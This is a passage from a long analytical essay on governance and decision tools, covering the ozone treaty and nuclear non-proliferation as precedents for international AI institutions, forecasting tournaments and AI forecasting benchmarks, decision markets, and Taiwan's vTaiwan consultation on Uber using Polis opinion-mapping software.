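The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. Levels in the atmosphere are falling much more slowly because the gases already released take decades to break down. Since their peak around 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the stratosphere over Antarctica have declined by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

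If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the scientific panel's 2022 assessment, cited in the same article. The panel's next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the American atmospheric agency. Antarctic recovery may take longer than the 2022 assessment projected. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

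The ozone hole's size in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. According to The Pulse of NH, Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at their peak.

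Judging what the treaty achieved requires guessing what would have happened without it. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the planet's ozone would be gone by 2065. This probably overstates the treaty's effect, since some countries would surely have acted alone as the damage became clear. But even a fraction of that effect would be a huge improvement in outcomes, which none of the citizens' assemblies could demonstrate.

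The treaty has also helped its members correct one of its side effects. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the parties agreed to cut them. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Nuclear control, from Baruch to Iraq

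The first plan for controlling nuclear technology was far bolder than the ozone treaty. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented it to a United Nations commission on behalf of the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. It would inspect countries freely, and no member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

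The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which governments would ban and destroy the weapons first and then work out controls. Each side's proposal required the other to take the first risk. The Soviets were also building their own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

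Governments settled for something weaker. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that countries weren't diverting it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, nearly 25 years after Hiroshima. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept the agency's checks, called safeguards. In return they gained access to civilian technology, and the five countries that already had weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

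Safeguards worked like an audit. A country declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked that none was missing. This did little to reveal material or buildings that a country had never declared, and Iraq exploited this weakness. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha during the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists worked secretly on a bomb elsewhere on the same site. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections.

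The agency's members then agreed on a remedy, the Additional Protocol of 1997. Under it, countries give inspectors more information about their nuclear activities, admit them to more places at short notice, and let them take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The members took six years to agree on the protocol, and it binds only countries that accept it. Most have done so, but Iran signed it in 2003 and never ratified it.

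In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The small number isn't all due to the treaty, because countries that don't want a bomb are the most willing to promise not to build one. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this statistically and found that membership still made countries less likely to pursue weapons. Their finding is evidence that the treaty helped, but the correction depends on measuring how much governments wanted weapons in the first place, which is hard for outsiders to do.

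### Did the design make the difference?

A sceptic can explain the ozone treaty's success with hardly any reference to its design. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes soon appeared, and compliance was cheap. The United States hardly needed a cleverly designed treaty to persuade it to act. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites American government estimates from the time that put the country's costs at $21 billion and its benefits at more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted.

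This explains why the United States led, but it explains the later history less well, because some of the favourable circumstances came partly from the treaty itself. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search as an agreement approached. The technology panel then spread news of what worked. Compliance was cheap for the United States but not for India, which had to wait for the fund. It seems that circumstances made an agreement likely and that its design made it stricter and wider than it would otherwise have been.

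Nuclear history shows how limited good design is when circumstances are bad. The authority Baruch proposed was, on paper, a much stronger institution than the IAEA. It failed because nuclear weapons were immensely valuable to two rivals, and neither had enough assurance, meaning evidence that the other parties are keeping an agreement. Many other countries had less reason to want a bomb, especially if an ally's nuclear weapons protected them, so a weaker agreement could succeed with them. American pressure also produced some of the restraint that admirers credit to the treaty, and it helped stop South Korea's and Taiwan's programmes.

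The ozone treaty's adjustment clause let negotiators bind everyone in eight months, whereas the nuclear treaty has no such clause and the IAEA has had to collect acceptances for decades. Governments would probably never have accepted a clause that let a two-thirds majority impose new inspections on their nuclear sites. They accepted one for refrigerants because the stakes were lower, so the best designs may be available only for easier problems.

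### Borrowing from these precedents for AI

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four bodies that governments could create for AI, each with existing or proposed models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would seek expert agreement on risks and opportunities, as the ozone treaty's scientific panel does.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The IAEA is one of its precedents.
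- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced systems. Its precedents include vaccine partnerships, the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel and the authority in Baruch's plan.
- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to models, on the pattern of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

They acknowledge difficulties with each institution. The commission would have little settled science to draw on and would have to resist politicisation. The standard-setter might fail to keep up with the technology or to persuade countries to take part. The collaborative might spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. The safety project might struggle to access companies' models or draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

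The first body is the closest to existing, since the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. But the ozone panels report to a meeting that can change binding limits, and no meeting has that power over frontier AI developers. Without one, an AI panel may inform people well and still not lead anyone to act on its findings.

How well the other models would transfer depends on whether AI resembles refrigerants or bombs:

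| Condition | Ozone chemicals | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, for now |
| Safer substitute | Yes, within years | For electricity, not for weapons | None of equal ability |
| Cheap compliance | Mostly | For countries with a protector | For testing, not for slowing down |
| Military value | Low | Very high | High |
| Outside check for cheating | Air samples | Material accounts and samples | Weak |
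| Agreement about the harm | Strong by 1988 | Strong | Weak |

The small number of producers is the most encouraging similarity. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models, and they depend on an even more concentrated supply of advanced chips. This may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, and warn that many more people could eventually have systems able to do serious harm. Regulators could then still monitor the most capable models but lose track of those that are slightly less capable.

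The ozone comparison breaks down over substitution. Hardly anyone buying a refrigerator cared which gas it used, so manufacturers could replace the dangerous gas without losing customers. With advanced AI, the general ability that customers and armies want is also the source of much of the danger. Some precautions, such as testing models and guarding them against theft, preserve that ability, much as changing the gas preserved refrigeration, but limiting how capable a model may become would take some of it away.

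Cheating would also be harder to catch than under the ozone treaty, where measurements of the air can reveal it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries had declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Detection under the treaty still has gaps. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties in Kigali discussed a mismatch between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, but decided only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

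A training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, but an inspector can't tell from outside what the chips are doing, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, though they think the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest. Proposals for AI-assisted inspection are meant to give rivals the assurance they lack.

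Trade limits look easier to copy, since modern AI needs chips that few companies can make. Ho and colleagues mention American, Japanese and Dutch controls that stop China from buying some chips and chipmaking machines. But a country outside the ozone treaty could end the trade limits against it by joining or by following the rules. China can't get the chips by signing a safety agreement, so the controls give it no reason to accept limits on its own developers.

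The adjustment clause may be the most useful thing to borrow, especially for technical rules that go out of date. But an exact copy would still be slow. Six months' notice before a meeting and six months' delay afterwards add up to at least a year. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the number of AI workers the world could run would grow about 25-fold in that time. An AI version would need notice periods of weeks, and governments would have to trust the procedure enough to accept rules they had hardly had time to read.

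They would also have to agree on the underlying treaty first. The Vienna Convention looked weak in 1985 because it restricted nothing, but it committed governments to keep talking, so they had a negotiation to return to when news of the Antarctic hole arrived. A similarly modest agreement on AI would be easier to reach than one like Baruch's proposal, but it would help only if a warning as clear as the ozone hole came early enough for governments to act on it.

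## Forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters

The ozone treaty's technology panel showed governments that they could afford deeper cuts, and governments then made them. Decision tools are meant to help similarly, by correcting the beliefs behind a choice. Anyone who picks a policy is implicitly predicting its effects, so more accurate predictions can lead to better choices. Forecasting is probably the best-tested tool of this kind.

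### Scoring a forecast

Researchers can only score a forecast if it is precise. An analyst who warns of "a real possibility" of war can claim to have been right whatever happens, whereas one who says 70 per cent builds up a record. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared gap between the forecast probability, p, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

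Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the first forecast scores 0.49 and the second still scores 0.25. Someone who knows nothing and always forecasts 0.5 therefore averages 0.25.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe instead of bluffing or hedging. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but reports p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and she can't change the second term, so she does best by reporting p = q, which makes the first term zero.

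One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events given a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Over many questions, though, researchers can measure two separate skills. A forecaster has good calibration if the events she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. She has good resolution if she gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution, because her forecast is the same on wet days and dry ones.

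### The intelligence community's tournament

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for America's intelligence agencies, ran a large forecasting tournament. According to the official account, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, five teams of researchers recruited volunteers and sent daily forecasts to an independent evaluator. They had to beat the plain average of another group's forecasts. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*.

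*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of experiments the team ran on its own volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams that discussed their reasoning online. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, they selected the 60 best performers, about 2 per cent of the total, called them "superforecasters" and put them in five elite teams.

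The table shows average scores from the second year on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half theirs to match the formula above.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
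| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always answers 50 per cent. Superforecasters did slightly better in the first week than the untrained people did in the last week. Superforecasters can therefore give a government good information while there is still time to use it.

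The top performers' scores did not fall in the second year, which suggests they hadn't merely been lucky in the first. It is less clear why they pulled so far ahead. The superforecasters updated much more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. But the researchers also put all of them in elite teams, so it is difficult to separate the effects of talent, teammates and effort.

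The last ingredient was aggregation, or combining many forecasts into one. The team's best algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the result away from 50 per cent, so an average of 70 per cent might become 90. This push makes sense because each person usually has only part of the evidence. If several well-informed people lean the same way for different reasons, their combined evidence is stronger than any one of them realises.

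According to the official account, all this made the team's forecasts about 70 per cent more accurate than the benchmark, measured by Brier score. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes team members' figures of 60 per cent for the first year and 78 per cent for the second. These gains are very large, but the benchmark was an unweighted average of other forecasters, which isn't how intelligence agencies normally work.

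The often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat professional analysts with access to secrets by 30 per cent is wrong, or at least garbled. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced it to a comparison between the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market and the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm, which drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. The researchers who made the comparison picked that algorithm after seeing the results, though several others did almost as well. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts, and a prediction market of volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market. Much of the advantage therefore came from how the algorithm combined forecasts, and the agencies could have applied the same method to their own staff's forecasts.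 It is still remarkable that amateurs reading the news came so close to analysts with access to secrets.

### What the agencies did with it

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract paying $1 trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60 per cent. The Pentagon dropped plans for a prediction market in 2003 after members of Congress objected to people profiting from predictions of terrorism. One member called the idea "unbelievably stupid", according to the Atlas Institute (2026). The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on a classified network in 2010, avoided that problem by using points instead of money.

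Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the market, but no office would take lasting responsibility for putting the results into intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council took the market on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mandate. Funding ended in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total. The agencies also circulated the tournament's training module, but none of the 25 officials they interviewed knew of any attempt to put the kind of forecast that had won the tournament into a finished report.

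Perhaps the agencies weren't convinced that the market was more accurate than their reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports with the market's prices, and Samotin and colleagues cite the market's greater accuracy as established. But the reports expressed their forecasts in words, so Stastny and Lehner had to ask other analysts to guess what probabilities the words implied. Critics replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that if these analysts were poor forecasters themselves, the reports would look worse than they were.

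Doubts about accuracy were only part of the officials' explanation. Of the 25, 60 per cent named bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48 per cent ignorance of how well the forecasts performed. Only 8 per cent thought the platforms were too hard to use, and the same share blamed opaque methods. Several described middle managers who feared a permanent record of their mistakes. An analyst had assumed the forecasters were "people who were bored" and had no real job. One official said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent.

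The percentages are only a rough guide, because Samotin and colleagues had contacted people who already knew the platforms, and officials can misjudge their own motives. Still, the tool had worked for years, and the analysts who ignored it could have used it at no extra charge. Their neglect of it is much better evidence for the bureaucratic objection to AI tools than one start-up's difficulty in finding customers. Most of the officials who complained of a lack of interest thought a single senior champion, especially one with a budget, could fix it. Sixty per cent of all the interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, although others expected such a rule to become a formality.

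### AI forecasters in 2026

Even officials who wanted superforecasts used to have trouble getting them, because hiring a team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasters are cheap and quick by comparison, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build them from general language models, adding software that searches for evidence and works out how often similar events have happened. Some start-ups combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

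The most trustworthy tests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In tests on past events, information about the outcome can leak into what the AI system reads. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* questions earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. Two live benchmarks avoid such leaks.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Half of the overall score comes from prediction-market questions and half from questions generated from databases, such as economic statistics. Results are given on the Brier Index, where always giving coin-flip odds scores 50 per cent and perfect foresight scores 100 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers had projected from earlier results that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026. The institute reported parity slightly sooner,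 in July 2026, when *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several models as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in disputing this, but it makes two reasonable points. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to use statistics to compare people and machines that answered different questions. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range.

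Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants are given the market's price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, of the 527 forecasters that had entered the benchmark by August 2026, none with enough results to test had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. A program that copied the price would have been hard to beat, so strong scores on these questions are weak evidence of independent insight.

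The other benchmark, FutureEval, has a current human comparison. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets teams of AI bots against its professional forecasters on the same questions. A head-to-head score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 gap about 94 per cent of the time. In February, Metaculus (2026) had published projections that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

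That result came from a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A ministry choosing an AI forecaster would therefore need to check each product's track record.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and humans came third and fourth. Entrants earn points for the accuracy of their forecasts, and that summer's questions all resolved by September. One was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares these cups to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests, even though its author works with Preseen. With so many entrants and only one season's questions, luck helps determine the winner,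 and a $5,000 prize pool won't persuade many experts to spend much time on the contest. The win matters mainly because it agrees with the better-controlled results.

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best humans on questions that resolve within months. How much more they can improve depends partly on how predictable the world is. On some subjects, elaborate methods barely beat simple statistics, which may mean forecasters are already near the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass top humans.

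AI has removed most of the cost and delay, and it can explain its reasoning, which some of the intelligence officials had found lacking in crowd forecasts, but it hasn't given officials a reason to care about forecasts. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers so far, according to a founder of Preseen in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, although Mantic has worked for the British government. A fund that acts on a good forecast keeps the profit, while an official who does so may get no credit and may leave a record that embarrasses the minister.

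### Decision markets

Most forecasts are about what will happen, but a policymaker needs to know how the outcome would change with her decision. Decision markets are meant to estimate this. Some traders bet on an outcome, such as next year's unemployment, on the condition that the government adopts a policy. Others bet on the same outcome on the condition that it doesn't. Once the government decides, the organisers refund all the bets that were conditional on the choice it didn't make. The difference between the two prices is supposed to measure the effect traders expect the policy to have.

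The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing with prediction markets, in a system he called futarchy. Citizens would still vote on goals, by electing representatives who would define a measure of national welfare. A proposal would become law if speculators' bets clearly indicated that it would raise that measure. Hanson argues that people who bet their own money have a reason to find out the truth and, unlike pundits, lose something when they are wrong. Futarchy would also solve the problem of getting forecasts used, because the law would require the government to act on them.

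The most serious objection is that the prices may reflect correlation rather than the policy's effect. Suppose a proposed AI safety law would halve the risk of a disaster in any circumstances. There is an even chance that the technology is very dangerous, in which case the law would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Otherwise, the law would cut it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Officials have private information about the danger, so they pass the law 80 per cent of the time if the danger is high but only 20 per cent if it is low.

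Traders who understand this should price the risk of disaster at 8.2 per cent if the law passes (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) and 5.6 per cent if it doesn't (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2). The law appears to make disaster more likely because it is more likely to pass when the danger is high. A government that followed these prices would reject the law, even though it halves the risk.

Defenders reply that the bias shrinks if traders know everything the decision-makers know when they decide, for instance because officials are allowed to trade too. They add that organisers could remove the bias by settling a small share of decisions by lottery and paying out only on bets about those decisions. But traders would then have little reason to study a question when their bets on it would almost certainly be refunded, and few governments would let a lottery decide whether to regulate frontier developers.

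AI forecasters can answer conditional questions without anyone organising a market. But about a year before the November 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts there still thought it was behind top superforecasters. An AI forecaster could try to reason about causes instead of reporting a correlation, but its answer would be hard to check because only one of the two policies being compared is ever adopted.

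### Forecasting AI itself

AI policy is a difficult subject for all these methods, and experts have a poor record of forecasting it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict long-term risks and nearer events that could test their judgement. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

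But both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where the worst possible is 1. The participants also underestimated AI's progress on several standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, which suggests the error was not just bad luck. Forecasters who start from how often things have happened before tend to be slow to adjust when a trend speeds up.

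They could recalibrate with enough feedback, which is how the tournament's volunteers improved. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so people soon learned where they had gone wrong. Forecasters who predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 get no feedback for decades, and if it does, there may be nobody left to score their forecasts. Researchers can instead ask about nearer warning signs, such as whether a model will pass a particular safety test next year, but someone can forecast those well and still be wrong about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100.

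Better forecasts would help most where people already share a goal. Two governments that each privately feared an AI disaster might slow down together if a trusted forecaster showed them both that the danger was near. But a company that expects to profit from a risk that mostly falls on others could believe a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of disaster and carry on anyway. The forecast would change the company's behaviour only if someone with power over the company acted on it, for example through a rule that fixes in advance what developers must do if the estimated risk passes a certain level. Companies would then have a strong interest in who makes the estimate.

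## Taiwan's online consultations and the spread of opinion-mapping software

Forecasts can help a government judge what a policy will do, but not what the public would accept. Citizens' assemblies can help with that, though they usually involve only about a hundred people. Since 2015, Taiwan has tried to consult thousands at once using opinion-mapping software, which groups participants by how they vote on short statements and finds statements that the groups agree on. People who argue for using AI in democracy often cite Taiwan's best-known consultation, about the ride-hailing company Uber. The dispute continued for about four years after the participants agreed, which accounts of the consultation usually leave out.

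### From an occupied parliament to vTaiwan

In March 2014, students occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China, which critics said the government had negotiated without enough openness. The occupation set off the Sunflower Movement and lasted about three weeks. Volunteers livestreamed the debates with support from Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became digital minister. Tang recalls in a transcript from moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, that some 20 civic groups finished with a coherent set of shared demands. By the end of the year, the government had declared public participation a national priority.

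A minister, Jaclyn Tsai, then asked for help at a hackathon of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteers who build software for public use. The volunteers turned her proposal into vTaiwan, a procedure for consulting the public on laws for the digital economy. People first discuss an issue online. Officials and scholars respond at a broadcast public meeting, and the interested parties then meet in person. Finally, the government is supposed to act on each point of agreement or explain why it can't. Officials from the responsible agencies have to take part, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, an account from the non-profit behind the software.

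The first topic was company law. On 1 February 2015, volunteers opened a discussion about a new legal form for small private companies, and the government sent a draft to the legislature on 1 May. Three months is very quick, but the question was technical and few people had strong feelings about it.

According to Tang, vTaiwan's legitimacy had depended on every domestic stakeholder taking part and agreeing, so that nobody in parliament or the press could deny the consensus. This did not work for Uber, a foreign company already operating in defiance of the transport ministry, so the organisers turned to an American program called Polis.

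### How Polis finds agreement

The organisers set a question and enter a few short statements to start the discussion. Participants can agree with, disagree with or pass on each statement and add their own, but they can't reply to anyone. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, Tang argues that people waste less time on divisive statements if there is no reply button.

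Nobody has time to vote on every statement, so the software chooses which ones to show each person. It strongly favours new statements, which would otherwise get few votes. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, calculates that a new statement gets roughly ten times the priority of an evenly divided one with twenty votes.

Polis keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most of the table stays empty. In the Uber consultation, 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, filling about 14 per cent of the cells. Polis therefore has to place people on a map using a small sample of their opinions, and it corrects for those who voted on very few statements.

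The software draws the map using principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying large tables. It finds the line along which participants' votes differ most, then a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Each person's positions along the two lines become their coordinates on the map. If people who want Uber drivers to have insurance also tend to want them to have professional licences, one line can represent both opinions. The map mostly leaves out opinions that don't fit either line.

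The next step is k-means clustering, which sorts the points into groups. The program places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle. Polis tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates people best. *It Takes Three to Converse* warns that choosing the number can be difficult even in the best of circumstances. It also reports that changing the random starting point left the groups identical in 97.8 per cent of cases. That shows the method is stable, but it could divide people the same way every time even if there were no real gap between the groups.

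Finally, Polis scores each statement for agreement across the groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes the use of Polis to write rules for an AI model, defines the score as a product. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a randomly chosen member would agree with the statement, and then it multiplies the groups' chances together. The estimate for one group is:

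(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Passes count as votes here. The extra 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only one member of a group has voted, and agreed, the estimate is two-thirds instead of 100 per cent. With no votes, it is one-half.

Suppose 98 people in one group and 48 in another vote on three statements:

| Statement | Agrees in larger group | Agrees in smaller group | Overall support | Score |
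|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 of 98 | 39 of 48 | 81% | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 |
| B | 97 of 98 | 9 of 48 | 73% | 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.20 |
| C | 97 of 98 | 23 of 48 | 82% | 0.98 × 0.48 = 0.47 |

Nearly three-quarters of voters support statement B, but its score is less than a third of A's because most of the smaller group rejects it. Polis also ranks A well above C, although a simple count would put C slightly ahead. Because Polis multiplies the groups' levels of support together, each group has something close to a veto, however few members it has.

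This is a sensible way to look for common ground, but the score depends on how the software divides people into groups. A statement that 80 per cent of each group agrees with scores 0.64 if there are two groups but only 0.41 if there are four, although the overall share of people who agree is the same. Polis also protects only the groups it detects. A small minority that votes like everyone else on most statements will be placed in a larger group and have no veto over the one statement it cares about.

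A deeper limitation is that people vote on one statement at a time, so they never have to choose between things they want. Someone can support cheaper fares, better-paid drivers and stricter safety rules all at once. In 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to gather ideas for a 25-year plan, and more than 80 per cent of respondents agreed with each of 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas. No county can afford to carry out that many, and planners can't tell from the votes which ones people would give up.

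### The Uber consultation, from first statement to regulation

The consultation was about whether UberX, Uber's cheaper service, had to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. A moderator entered the first statements on 30 June 2015. Some let participants identify themselves, such as "I am a Taxi driver", and others proposed rules on insurance or tax. Voting officially opened on 15 July. Moats and Tseng reconstructed the consultation day by day in *Sorting a Public?*. Polis divided the participants into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two by the third.

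Over four weeks, people wrote statements designed to appeal to both sides. One of the most successful was that the government should use the opportunity to make the taxi industry improve its management and quality, so that drivers and riders would get the same standard of service as Uber's. It had 95 per cent support across all the groups, according to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*. The agreement was real and probably useful to officials, who might have assumed the two sides had nothing in common. But Uber's supporters could back the statement without giving anything up, and it didn't settle what the law should require of Uber.

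The points of agreement became the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August 2015. By Tang's count, 1,875 people attended, mostly by livestream, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its insurance with the ministry. A taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on mutually agreeable terms. The largest taxi company promised better service if it could adjust its prices to demand.

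The government took almost nine months to respond. On 23 May 2016, three days after President Tsai Ing-wen took office, it agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and higher-end services could take bookings through an app if they did not undercut existing fares. Shareable expected these changes to begin that July, about a year after the first statement. The voting that produced the agreement took four weeks, and most of the year went on the meeting, the change of government and the work inside the ministries.

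The new rules did not settle the dispute, because Uber did not follow them. In November 2016, after the public had spent a summer debating its future, Uber urged the president to let the people decide whether it could stay (Toh, 2016, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*). The government chose legal enforcement instead. Tang listed three tactics: cancelling the company's permission to invest in Taiwan, pursuing it for tax, and fining its drivers. The legislature then raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million, roughly US$800,000. Uber suspended service in February 2017 and returned two months later, using cars and drivers from rental companies.

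Taxi drivers complained that this was the same business under another name. In May 2019 the transport ministry approved Article 103-1, a rule that stopped rental companies from operating like taxis. Uber protested that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments posted on the government's participation website. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint shows that an online consultation does little to bind a ministry that has already decided.

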